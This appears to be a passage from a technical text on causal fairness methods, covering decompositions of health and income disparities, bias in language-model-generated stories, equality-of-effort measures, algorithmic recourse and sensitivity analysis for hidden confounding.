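An earlier paper, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), analysed deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care. It used records of 1,035,890 Australian patients, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous, and 38,844 patients of a Boston hospital, of whom 4,640 were African-American and the rest white. The covariates were age, sex and, in Australia only, socioeconomic status. The mediators were chronic illness, reason for admission and severity of illness. The table gives the minority death rate minus the majority rate, in percentage points.

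| Part of the gap | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Whole gap | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The death-rate gaps in Australia and Boston have opposite signs, but each component of the gap has the same sign in both places. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They also had worse chronic health and more emergency admissions, which raised it.

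The direct part is harder to explain, because being in the minority appears to protect patients. Plečko and colleagues doubt a biological cause, since the effect appeared in two populations with very different ancestry and mainly in patients admitted for medical rather than surgical reasons. They suggest that minority patients have worse access to primary care, so they end up in intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason. If many of these extra patients had a better chance of survival than their records suggest, the minority death rate would fall even if being in the minority protected no one.

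This is the same selection problem as in the police records. A direct effect includes every influence that does not pass through a recorded mediator, and here those influences may be unrelated to how doctors treat patients. The classification of covariates is also open to question. If being Indigenous lowers a person's socioeconomic status, that status is a mediator, and part of the effect counted as spurious should be counted as indirect.

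### Text from language models

In 2026 researchers began to apply the same decomposition to the output of language models. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested ten models whose weights are public, using three US surveys. For one survey, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 people from the survey.
2. Give the model each person's race, sex and age, and ask for a story that mentions the person's education, income and whether they smoke marijuana every month.
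3. Have a second model extract those facts from the story.
4. Estimate the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race in the stories, and compare them with the effects in the survey.

In other versions, the researcher also supplied the real education and income, or let the model generate everything. Comparing the versions shows at which step the model departs from the survey.

The table shows two of the largest departures. It gives the effects, in percentage points, of being Black or Hispanic rather than white. The marijuana stories used real race, sex and age, while for diabetes the model generated every variable.

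| Outcome | Source | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | Survey | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Monthly marijuana use | Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 |
| Diabetes | Survey | 5.7 | 2.7 | −5.2 |
| Diabetes | Qwen 3.5 27B | −1.8 | −6.3 | −1.6 |

With all the parts added together, minority respondents were 1.8 percentage points less likely than white respondents to use marijuana monthly, but in Gemma's stories they were 10.6 points more likely. Both reversals of a direct effect are statistically significant.

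Across the ten models, 7% to 44% of the effects that disadvantaged the protected group in the surveys changed sign in the generated text. Some reversals may be noise, because the count is based on estimated signs and several of the true effects are close to zero. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their biases than models from different developers. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the study excluded closed models because of cost, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

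With a language model, an analyst can change the word "White" to "Black" in a prompt and leave every other word alone. When the prompt also states education and income, the analyst can therefore estimate the direct effect on the text by experiment. The survey effects used for comparison still depend on all the assumptions above.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, also remove chosen effects from generated text. Their software fits a model to survey data, alters it to remove the unwanted effects, and draws values for education, employment and salary from the altered model. The language model then only has to write a story containing these values. When the researchers removed every effect, the 95% interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons across four language models. The test covered only the stated facts,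 so the wording of a story could still be stereotyped.

### Who decides which paths count

An indirect effect can combine paths that people judge differently. Suppose half of s+ applicants and a quarter of s− applicants have a degree. A degree raises the chance of good credit by 0.40 in both groups, and the lender does not consider it separately. Education then accounts for 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 of the 0.30 difference in good credit. The other 0.20 might come from errors in credit files that mostly affect s−. Since good credit raises the chance of approval by 0.40 in s+, the indirect effect of 0.12 is the sum of path-specific effects of 0.04 through education and 0.08 through the errors.

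| Judgment | Part of the gap that counts as discrimination |
|---|---|
| Any difference due to credit records is legitimate | 0.14 |
| Only differences in credit due to education are legitimate | 0.22 |
| No difference is legitimate | 0.26 |

All three rows use the same data and graph. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect with the legal doctrine of disparate treatment. They connect the choice of which indirect paths to count as legitimate with business necessity, the defense that an employer or lender needs to use a variable. If credit records were weak predictors of repayment, counting the path through them as legitimate would be included-variable bias.

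For some combinations of paths, the data cannot identify the effect without stronger assumptions. This would happen if the lender also considered education directly and a regulator allowed it to use credit records but not education. Education would then have to take its s+ value where it affects credit and its s− value where it affects the decision. Okanović and colleagues give a sufficient condition for avoiding this problem, which is that anyone who allows a variable must also allow those of its direct causes that the protected attribute affects.

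Sorting variables into covariates and mediators can matter even more. Berarducci and colleagues twice decomposed the effect of being female on the chance of earning $50,000 or less, using US census data. First they treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, and the direct effect was about 16 points of a 19-point gap. Then they treated family relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The direct effect was −0.5 points, the indirect effect 1.0, and the spurious part 16.8 of a 17.4-point gap. (The gap itself should not depend on this choice, so the two samples or their coding must differ slightly.)

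Berarducci and colleagues read the second result as showing no substantial discrimination. That reading is hard to accept because the relationship variable is usually coded with separate categories for husbands and wives. Among married people it nearly determines sex, so there is hardly any overlap between men and women, and being a wife instead of a husband is plainly a result of being female. The first version is questionable too, since sex may affect education. Their software has a language model write up such results for people without training in causal inference, who may not notice how much the results depend on how the variables are sorted.

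Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that these choices require knowledge of the field and consideration of the people affected, but in their software the user makes them. A lender that analyzes its own decisions has an interest in classifying as many paths as possible as legitimate. A court or regulator would do better to settle the list of legitimate paths before anyone calculates an effect. Without such a list, the analyst can report 0.14, 0.22 and 0.26 together and state the judgment behind each.

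## Estimating the effect of a legitimate attribute

A refused loan applicant usually can't change her sex or race, but she may be able to improve her credit record or get more education. She may want to know how much she would have to improve one of these before approval became likely, and whether a man with a similar file would need the same improvement. Both questions concern the effect of a legitimate attribute T on the decision. The analyst now estimates this effect separately for the groups s+ and s−.

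*Fairness through Equality of Effort* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) turns these questions into definitions and applies all three techniques to one real dataset. The results show how much their estimates can differ.

### Minimum effort and equality of effort

Suppose T has ordered levels, such as credit grades. The analyst chooses a threshold γ for the chance of approval and finds the lowest level at which a group reaches it:

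Ψ(γ) = the smallest t for which E[Y(t)] ≥ γ

where E is the mean over the group. An applicant now at level tᵢ needs a minimum effort of Ψ(γ) − tᵢ. Equality of effort holds at γ if Ψ(γ) is the same for both groups. Otherwise, the effort discrepancy is

δ(γ) = Ψ₊(γ) − Ψ₋(γ)

A negative value means s− applicants need a higher level. The average effort discrepancy (AED) is the mean of δ(γ) over the thresholds of interest.

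For example, a lender grades credit from 0 to 4, and the analyst has estimated these approval rates:

| Credit grade | s+ | s− |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.5, s+ applicants need grade 2 and s− applicants need grade 3, so the discrepancy is −1. It is also −1 at 0.7 and is 0 at 0.6 and 0.8, so the AED is −0.5. Equality of effort can therefore hold at some thresholds even though s− applicants have a lower approval rate at every grade. At a threshold of 0.83, no grade is enough for s− applicants, so the discrepancy is undefined.

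The size of an effort gap also depends on how much T affects approval. Suppose T is continuous, each grade of T raises the approval rate by 0.15 in both groups, and the rate for s− is 0.10 lower than the rate for s+ at every value of T. Then s− applicants need 0.10/0.15, or two thirds of a grade, more than s+ applicants to have the same approval rate. If each grade raises the rate by 0.05, they need two more grades. An error in the estimated effect of T therefore causes an error in the estimated effort gap, even if the estimated gap in approval rates is correct.

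### Procedures for a treatment with several levels

With outcome regression, the analyst averages the group's predicted outcomes at each level of T, using a model with interactions between T and the covariates. The lowest level whose average reaches γ is Ψ(γ). If the model is linear, the analyst can solve for it directly:

Ψ(γ) = {γ − mean(β₀ + β₂Xᵢ)} / mean(β₁ + β₃Xᵢ)

and then round up to an available level. (The formula in the paper omits the Xᵢ, presumably by mistake.)

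Weighting needs a separate score for each level. The generalized propensity score, which the economist Guido Imbens introduced in 2000, is

r(t, x) = P(T = t | X = x)

Each person has a score r(t, x) for each level t, and these scores add up to 1. To estimate how people now at level t would fare at level t′, the analyst averages the outcomes of people at t′, weighting each person by r(t, x)/r(t′, x). With two levels, these are the odds weights for the ATT. To estimate the mean outcome at t′ over a whole group, the analyst uses the weight 1/r(t′, x) instead.

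Suppose a group has 200 applicants with steady jobs and 200 without. The lowest grade includes 20% of those with steady jobs and 50% of those without, and the top grade includes 50% and 20%. The lender approves 90% of the top-grade applicants with steady jobs and 60% of those without, which gives 114 of 140, or 0.81. To represent people at the lowest grade, the 100 top-grade applicants with steady jobs each get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the 40 without each get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted approval rate is (40 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6)/140 = 0.69. If the threshold for the approval rate is 0.7, using the unweighted rate would lead to the wrong conclusion that the top grade would be enough for the lowest-grade applicants to meet it.

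Huang and colleagues estimate effects with this normalized formula, which is standard. But their introduction gives a different formula for a two-valued treatment and calls it unbiased. That formula divides each weighted sum by the number of people in that treatment group, the mistake that gave an effect of −0.50 in the loan data. It also gives everyone the weight 1/e(X), including untreated people. Applied as written, it gives 1.06 − 0.58 = 0.48 for the loan data, where the effect is 0.22.

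With a structural causal model, the analyst sets T to t and multiplies the remaining factors, as in the truncated factorization. For a subgroup defined by characteristics z that T does not affect,

P(Y(t) = y | z) = Σ Π P(v | pa_V) / P(z)

The product runs over every variable except T, and the sum runs over the covariates that z does not specify. If T affects one of those covariates, the covariate changes along with T in this formula, whereas regression and weighting hold it fixed.

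### The census-income study

Huang and colleagues used the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark from the 1994 US census. The outcome is an income above $50,000, the treatment is education, and the protected attribute is sex. "Effort" here means the education needed for a given chance of a high income, because no one person decides the outcome.

They grouped 16 categories of education into five levels. The other variables were age, marital status, type of employer and weekly working hours, each reduced to two values because the data were sparse. For the structural causal model, they learned a graph with the PC algorithm at a significance level of 0.01. They put sex and age in the first tier, income in the last, and everything else in between, so that no arrow could point to an earlier tier.

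The table gives the estimated chance of a high income if everyone of that sex had each level of education.

| Education | Men: weighting | Men: regression | Men: SCM | Women: weighting | Women: regression | Women: SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: up to 6th grade | 0.196 | 0.086 | 0.164 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| 1: 7th to 10th grade | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.239 | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.075 |
| 2: 11th grade to high school diploma | 0.513 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.221 |
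| 3: some college or associate degree | 0.736 | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.416 | 0.497 | 0.469 |
| 4: bachelor's degree or higher | 0.842 | 0.933 | 0.859 | 0.485 | 0.807 | 0.706 |

All three techniques give men a higher chance than women at every level, and their estimates for men roughly agree. Their estimates for women at the top level range from 0.485 to 0.807. The gap between men and women at that level is 0.357 with weighting, 0.153 with the structural causal model and 0.126 with regression. Huang and colleagues describe the three sets of estimates as "generally consistent", which is not true of women at the top level.

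These differences change the answer to the question about effort. The next table gives the lowest sufficient level of education for men and for women.

| Threshold | Weighting | Regression | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.49 | 2 and none | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 0.50 | 2 and none | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 0.70 | 3 and none | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 0.80 | 4 and none | 4 and 4 | 4 and none |

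Huang and colleagues illustrate their method at a threshold of 0.7 with the SCM estimates, which give a discrepancy of one level of education. Regression gives the same discrepancy, but with weighting no level is enough for women. Weighting gives the same result for women at 0.5, where the techniques also give different answers for men. Lowering that threshold to 0.49 changes the answers for men under two techniques and for women under one. At 0.8, regression implies equality of effort, while with the other two techniques no level is enough for women.

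The techniques also disagree about people now at the lowest level of education. If women in this group had the top level instead, their chance of a high income would be 0.497 with weighting, 0.693 with regression and 0.754 with the SCM. Huang and colleagues say that these women need level 4 to reach a chance of 0.5, but the weighting estimate is just below that. The SCM estimate is higher than the regression estimate for this group, but lower for women in general. With regression, these women would do worse at the top level than women in general (0.693 against 0.807), and with the SCM they would do better (0.754 against 0.706).

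### Possible causes of the disagreement

Huang and colleagues note that each technique may be unreliable when its assumptions fail, but they don't investigate these differences. They also report no standard errors, balance checks or effective sample sizes, so any explanation is tentative.

One possibility is that a few women in sparse cells had large weights and pulled the weighting estimate down. Four two-valued covariates and five levels of education make 80 cells for each sex. According to *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026), the dataset has 16,192 women, or about 200 per cell, but they are unlikely to be spread evenly. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that men outnumber women by at least five to one among highly educated people with high incomes.

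The form of the regression could also affect the estimates. The equation in the paper is linear in T, so if education enters as a number from 0 to 4, the averaged predictions must rise by the same amount at each level. But the published estimates rise unevenly (by 0.128, 0.277, 0.290 and 0.152 for men), so the fitted model was probably different. Above level 1, the estimates for women rise by nearly equal steps in log-odds (1.47, 1.44 and 1.44), much as they would in a logistic regression. A logistic regression would overstate the chance at the top level if the benefit of education tails off there, as the weighting estimates suggest.

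The techniques could also estimate different effects because of the covariates. Education may affect working hours, type of employer and marital status. *Causal Humility* (2026), which applies three causal discovery methods to the same dataset, notes that several of these variables have more than one plausible causal interpretation. Huang and colleagues put education and hours in the same tier, which allowed an arrow between them in either direction.

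Suppose a degree raises the share of women who work full time from 50% to 80%, and a third of women have degrees, so 60% work full time overall. Among women with degrees, 60% of full-time workers and 20% of the others have high incomes. If hours change with education, the chance of a high income with a degree is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. If the analyst adjusts for hours by using the overall 60% share instead, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. A degree is therefore enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 in the first case but not in the second, although both calculations are correct.

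This could explain why the SCM's estimate differs from the other two, but not the largest difference, which is between weighting and regression. If those two techniques adjust for the same covariates in the same population, they have the same estimand, and saturated versions of both would give identical estimates as long as no cell was empty. The difference of 0.322 therefore comes from the fitted models, or from an unreported difference in the data or population, rather than from the techniques themselves.

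### Checking the data

Huang and colleagues report 65,123 records, but the dataset's documentation, the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, lists 48,842, with 32,561 for training and 16,281 for testing. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) gives the same total. The excess of 16,281 records equals the size of the test set, so the most likely explanation is that somebody combined the full dataset with a second copy of the test file. The 65,123 figure also appears in two earlier papers by three of the same researchers, *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) and *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016).

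If so, the duplicates should have little effect on the estimated averages, because the test file is a random third of the data. But they would make the sample seem a third larger than it is, so the PC algorithm would treat some chance associations as significant and keep too many arrows.

The study's estimates also conflict with the income figures for the dataset, and this mismatch matters more than the first. According to the documentation, 24% of people in the file have incomes above $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that this income is at the 89th percentile for women, so about 11% of women earned more. The file has two men for every woman, so the share for men must be about 30%. But the study's estimates imply that about 20% of women and 50% of men would have high incomes if nobody had more than a high school diploma. Few people in the file have less education than level 2, so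 the real shares should be close to those estimates or higher. Duplicated records can't explain the gap, because they barely change the proportions. Unless the study used a rebalanced sample or an unusual coding, its estimates are too high, and reaching many of the thresholds above would take more education than the study suggests.

### Groups and similar individuals

Even accurate estimates would not show that employers treat women worse, because the comparison averages over the distribution of covariates within each sex. Suppose that at level 3, 80% of full-time workers and 20% of part-time workers have high incomes, whatever their sex. If 80% of men and 50% of women work full time, the average probability of a high income is 0.68 for men and 0.50 for women. At a threshold of 0.6, level 3 is enough for men but not for women, although men and women who work the same hours have the same probability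 of a high income.

Marital status may matter more than hours worked in these data. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* estimates that the effect of sex on income is 0.175 through marital status and 0.025 directly. Huang and colleagues accept that a plain comparison may be inappropriate when the groups differ in this way, and suggest estimating path-specific effects instead.

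They also compare men and women with similar characteristics. For three women chosen at random, the difference at the top level of education was 0.137, 0.027 and 0.144. At a threshold of 0.5, two of the women would need education level 4, while similar men would need level 3. The third would not reach the threshold at any level, while similar men would reach it at level 4. Three women are too few to measure how common such gaps are, but this comparison is closer to what a refused applicant would ask.

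### Removing the gap from the data

Huang and colleagues also propose a way to alter a dataset so that it satisfies equality of effort before anyone trains a model on it. They fit separate outcome regressions for the two groups by minimizing

Σᵢ (predicted outcome − yᵢ)² + λ × AED²

where λ sets the weight on equal effort. They then replace each person's recorded outcome with a random 0 or 1, drawn with the probability that the new regression predicts.

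With λ = 5, the average difference between men's and women's expected outcomes across the five education levels was −0.014. Averaging the original estimates in the same way gives 0.19 with regression or the SCM and 0.27 with weighting. Huang and colleagues compared their method with one from 2015 that alters the covariates so that nobody can predict sex from them. The older method left a difference of 0.263 and changed the data slightly more, with a χ² distance of 37,997 compared with 34,778 for theirs. But it was designed to equalize outcomes overall, not effort, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison.

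The penalty uses only the average discrepancy, which can be zero even if the groups need different levels at every threshold. For example, women might need one more level than men at 0.3 and one fewer at 0.7. The method also removes the whole gap, including any part due to legitimate factors such as hours. The new outcomes are not records of what happened to anyone.

### Effort as rank within a group

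Huang and colleagues count every step between levels as equal and ignore its cost, as they acknowledge. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, measure effort by how far a person would have to rise within their own group. For an attribute where higher values are better, the effort of moving from x to x′ is

max{0, Q_s(x′) − Q_s(x)}

where Q_s(x) is the share of group s at or below x. Suppose grade 2 is at the 40th percentile of s+ and the 60th of s−, and grade 3 is at the 60th and 90th. Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 then takes an effort of 0.20 in s+ and 0.30 in s−. By Huang and colleagues' measure, both efforts are one grade.

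The rank measure assumes that if few members of a group have reached a level, that level is hard for the group to reach. This is plausible for degrees if poverty keeps people out of college, but less so if the groups prefer different careers.

Heidari and colleagues derive three tests of unfairness from this measure. The tests compare how much the average member of each group can gain from a fixed effort, how much effort a fixed gain requires, and the largest gain net of effort. Heidari and colleagues applied them to models that predict students' grades. This measure was also sensitive to the threshold, since the second test found the same linear model unfair to men, unfair to women or fair to both, depending on the size of the gain.

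### Changing an algorithm's decision

If an algorithm makes the decision, the analyst can calculate its output for any file and doesn't need to estimate the outcome equation. Research on recourse concerns which changes to an applicant's file would reverse a refusal. Causal inference is still necessary, because a change in one attribute may affect others.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, define both versions of the problem. Suppose a logistic model approves applicants whose score z = wᵀx + b reaches a cutoff c. If every attribute costs the same to change by one unit, the smallest change that reverses a refusal has size

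(c − z) / ‖w‖ if the attributes change separately

(c − z) / ‖Pᵀw‖ if changes carry over from one attribute to another

The matrix P comes from a linear structural causal model and gives the total effect of changing each attribute on all the others. Suppose an applicant's score is 1 below the cutoff, and the score gives income a weight of 0.6 and the debt ratio a weight of −0.8. If neither attribute affects the other, reaching the cutoff takes an effort of 1. If each additional unit of income also lowers the debt ratio by half a unit, the effort falls to 1/√(1.0² + 0.8²) = 0.78.

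If P and the costs are the same for everyone, causal effort in this model is the same multiple of ordinary effort for every applicant, so allowing for causal effects can't change which group needs more effort. It could if, for example, extra income reduced women's debt ratios less than men's.

Fang and colleagues studied 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. About 7% of the women and about 7% of the men defaulted. Even when the model approved men and women at nearly equal rates, the women it refused were further from approval than the men it refused. Penalizing the gap in ordinary effort cut that gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy. Penalizing the gap in causal effort cut that gap by more than 90%, but reduced accuracy more and raised expected loan losses.

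The evidence for the original gap is rather weak. The largest difference between men's and women's cumulative effort distributions averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093. The data also contain only loans that lenders actually made, so the refusals come from the model rather than from lenders. Fang and colleagues add that an effort gap alone is not evidence of unfair treatment, because one group's refused applicants may be riskier.

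Fairness in recourse can also conflict with other definitions of fairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes 2022 work on counterfactually fair models, which would make the same decision about a person if that person belonged to another group. Such a model can still make recourse harder for one group if the attributes affect one another differently in the two groups.

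Comparing effort only among refused applicants can also miss unequal refusal rates. If a lender refuses 20% of s+ applicants and 50% of s− applicants, and each refused applicant needs two more credit grades, the average burden is 0.4 grades per applicant in s+ and 1.0 in s−. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) therefore proposes measuring recourse together with decision and error rates.

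In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue against treating effort as the distance to approval, because that distance changes whenever the lender changes its model and has no meaning for people who are already approved. They instead measure past effort, by multiplying a person's disadvantage by the recent trend in an attribute such as income. In an experiment with 149 people, judgments of how much two households differed correlated more strongly with differences in their income trends (0.79) than with differences in their total income (0.65).

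The experiment supports the use of trends, but the measure of disadvantage is harder to defend. Nguyen and colleagues lacked data on childhood poverty, so they used the average poverty rate for each person's race. A Black applicant and a white applicant with identical income histories therefore get effort scores that differ by a factor of three, even if the white applicant grew up poor and the Black applicant did not.

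## Checking an estimate against experiments and hidden confounding

In the census-income study, the three techniques disagreed about women with the most education, which clearly signaled a problem. The estimates could still have been wrong if they had agreed, because outcome regression, weighting and back-door adjustment in a structural causal model all estimate the same quantity from the same covariates. A missing confounder therefore biases all three equally, as happened in the loan data without the jobs column.

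Agreement between models is evidence that the estimate doesn't depend much on the choice of model, but it is hardly evidence about confounders that every model omits. Agreement between methods with different assumptions is stronger evidence, such as when back-door adjustment and front-door adjustment through a mediator give the same effect.

### Negative controls and placebo outcomes

A negative control outcome is one that the treatment can't affect but the suspected hidden confounders can. The analyst repeats the main analysis with this outcome in place of the real one. The treatment's true effect on it is zero, so an estimate far from zero suggests confounding. If the outcome dates from before the treatment, economists call this a placebo test.

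The economist Robert LaLonde ran such a test in 1986. The National Supported Work program had randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects either to up to 12 months of training or to a control group. LaLonde kept the trained men but replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). He then estimated the training's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training began, adjusting for age, schooling and race.

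| Comparison group | "Effect" on 1975 earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | −$21 | $378 |
| CPS | −$4,654 | $509 |
| PSID | −$7,624 | $851 |

In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) repeated the test with modern estimators on a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings are known. Even after adjusting for those earnings, every estimator gave a large negative effect with both surveys. Restricting the samples to comparable men made the estimates more stable but did not bring them to zero.

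The main estimate may be unbiased even if the placebo test fails, because the main analysis also adjusts for 1975 earnings, which may remove the confounding that the test detected. But the test could also have failed because of an unrecorded trait, such as perseverance, that affects later earnings too.

Passing a placebo test doesn't rule out hidden confounding, because a confounder can arise after the placebo outcome is measured. For example, many adults enter training just after losing a job, which their earlier earnings can't predict. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) found in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* that their estimates missed the resulting drop in earnings in the year of enrollment but were accurate for later years.

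### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis supposes that a hidden confounder exists and asks how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the lender can see whether an applicant has savings, but the analyst can't. Savings raise the chance of approval by γ, whatever the applicant's job and record. Among applicants with the same job status, the share with savings is higher by δ for those with clean records. Every estimate that adjusts only for jobs is then too high by

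bias = γ × δ

To remove the whole effect of 0.22, the product has to be 0.22.

| Difference in the share with savings (δ) | Effect of savings on approval (γ) |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 |

The second row could arise if, among applicants with a steady job, 85% of those with a clean record and 35% of those with a blemished record had savings, and if those shares were 70% and 20% among applicants without a steady job. The record's true effect would then be −0.12 with a steady job and 0.18 without one, which averages to zero over all applicants.

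It is easier to judge whether this is plausible by comparing savings with jobs, a confounder recorded in the files. Omitting jobs would cause a bias of 0.134, so omitting savings would have to cause about 1.6 times as much bias to bring the effect to zero. If omitting savings caused the same bias as omitting jobs, the effect would fall to about 0.09. A bias of 0.155, slightly more than that from jobs, would bring zero into the 95% interval.

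Rosenbaum and Rubin published a more general method in a second 1983 paper, for a binary hidden attribute and a binary outcome. For each profile of observed covariates, the analyst supplies the share of people with the hidden attribute, the odds ratio between the attribute and the treatment, and the odds ratios between the attribute and the outcome with and without treatment. These numbers and the observed proportions determine the effect. Suppose half of each job group has savings and all the odds ratios are equal.

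| Odds ratios for savings | Average effect of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 0.00 |

For comparison, a steady job multiplies the odds of a clean record by 4. It multiplies the odds of approval by 2.7 for applicants with clean records and by 9.3 for those without. Jung and colleagues adapted this method for their study of police frisks and concluded that the disparities would remain even with substantial hidden confounding.

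Hidden confounding can also conceal an effect. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) uses 308 observations from LaLonde's data, for which an ordinary regression estimates that training raised earnings by about 7%. The estimate rises to at least 0.44 in log earnings, or about 55%, when the analysis allows for two hidden types of worker and makes one further assumption.

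### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose a single number that analysts can report with any regression coefficient. The robustness value is the share of the remaining variance that hidden confounders would have to explain, in both the treatment and the outcome, to bring the coefficient to zero:

RV = ½ { √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² }, where f = |t| / √df

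Here t is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and df is the regression's residual degrees of freedom. In the additive loan regression, the coefficient is 0.253, t is 8.2 and df is 997, so f is 0.26 and the robustness value is 23%. A confounder could not reduce the estimate to zero if it explained less than 23% of both the variance in credit records and the variance in decisions that records leave unexplained. One that explained 18% of both would make the estimate statistically insignificant. Jobs explain about 10% of each.

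This robustness value belongs to the additive coefficient, which is not the ATE. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the approach to average treatment effects and to estimates from machine learning. Their bound is

|bias| ≤ √{ E[(Y − μ)²] × E[α²] } × √{ R²_Y × R²_α / (1 − R²_α) }

where μ is the outcome model's prediction and α is the inverse probability weight, with a minus sign for untreated people. R²_Y is the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that the confounder explains. R²_α is the share of the variation in the correct weights, which would use the confounder too, that the recorded covariates miss.

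For the loan data, the two means are 0.182 and 5.35. If R²_Y and R²_α are both 20%, the bound is 0.22, so the robustness value for the ATE is about 20%. Poor overlap makes an estimate more sensitive to hidden confounding. For example, if 98% of applicants with steady jobs had clean records, E[α²] would rise from 5.35 to about 32, and the same confounder could cause more than twice the bias.

### Bounds for effects that are not identified

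An analyst who doesn't want to assume any limit on the confounder's strength can use the standard bounds, which were applied earlier to the credit course. Here they put the effect of a clean record between −0.30 and 0.70. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so a useful answer requires a further assumption.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, compute narrower ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects:

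1. Use the FCI algorithm to find causal graphs that fit the data.
2. Discard graphs that contradict what people know about the variables.
3. For each remaining graph, sample many structural causal models that fit the data, and calculate the effect in each one.
4. Pool the results from all the graphs and report their mean and an interval.

They applied the method to COMPAS, software that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. They found a positive spurious effect on the score for African-American defendants compared with everyone else, and a negative direct effect of being old instead of young. The pooling in step 4 gives every graph equal weight, so if more than 40 graphs remain, a 95% interval can leave out every effect size that one of them implies. An analyst who doesn't know which graph is right should also report the range for each graph.

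### LaLonde's data and forty years of reanalysis

Researchers can measure the bias directly with a randomized experiment. LaLonde tested whether regression with the survey comparison groups could reproduce the experiment's results. In the experiment, training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. Regressions with every available covariate estimated the effect as −$805 with the CPS men as controls and −$1,228 with the PSID men. He concluded that nonexperimental evaluations of training programs may contain "large and unknown biases".

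Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They used the men with known 1974 earnings, for whom the experimental benchmark is $1,794. They came close to that figure by comparing trained men only with survey men who had similar propensity scores. This subset of the data has become a standard test for new estimators, including the pre-trained networks described earlier.

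Imbens and Xu applied modern regression, matching, weighting and doubly robust estimators to the same subset. They also trimmed the samples to men with comparable covariates and recalculated the benchmark for those who remained.

| Comparison group | Benchmark | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, full sample | $1,794 | All positive, several near the benchmark |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | All near the benchmark |
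| PSID, full sample | $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | All negative |

Trimming brought the estimates closer to each other in both surveys, but in the PSID they had the wrong sign (though the standard errors are too large to rule out chance). Even with the CPS, the success was partly luck. The placebo test failed, and in LaLonde's original sample of men most modern estimates are negative, although the benchmark is $886. Estimates for men with particular characteristics were also poor, ranging from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS sample, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

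*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, a 2026 reanalysis, trims the samples differently. Its estimates with the CPS range from about $1,100 to $2,400, against a benchmark of $1,761. With the PSID, its regression, weighting and doubly robust estimates are all around $1,000, against a benchmark of $1,775. Comparing a different set of men changed the sign of the PSID estimates, while the choice among these three estimators made little difference.

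### Students who chose their own training

The men in the surveys lived in different places and answered different questionnaires from the men in the experiment, so LaLonde's comparison mixes these differences with self-selection. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers*, isolated self-selection from such differences by randomizing twice. They first randomly assigned 445 psychology students to one of two arms. In the first arm, they randomly assigned 235 students to a short training session in either mathematics or vocabulary. In the second, 210 students chose which training to take. Students from both arms attended the same sessions and took the same test.

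The table shows how many points each kind of training added to the score in its own subject.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized arm | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Self-selected arm, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Linear regression | 3.85 | 8.21 |
| Propensity score weighting | 3.67 | 8.22 |
| Grouping by propensity score | 3.72 | 8.15 |
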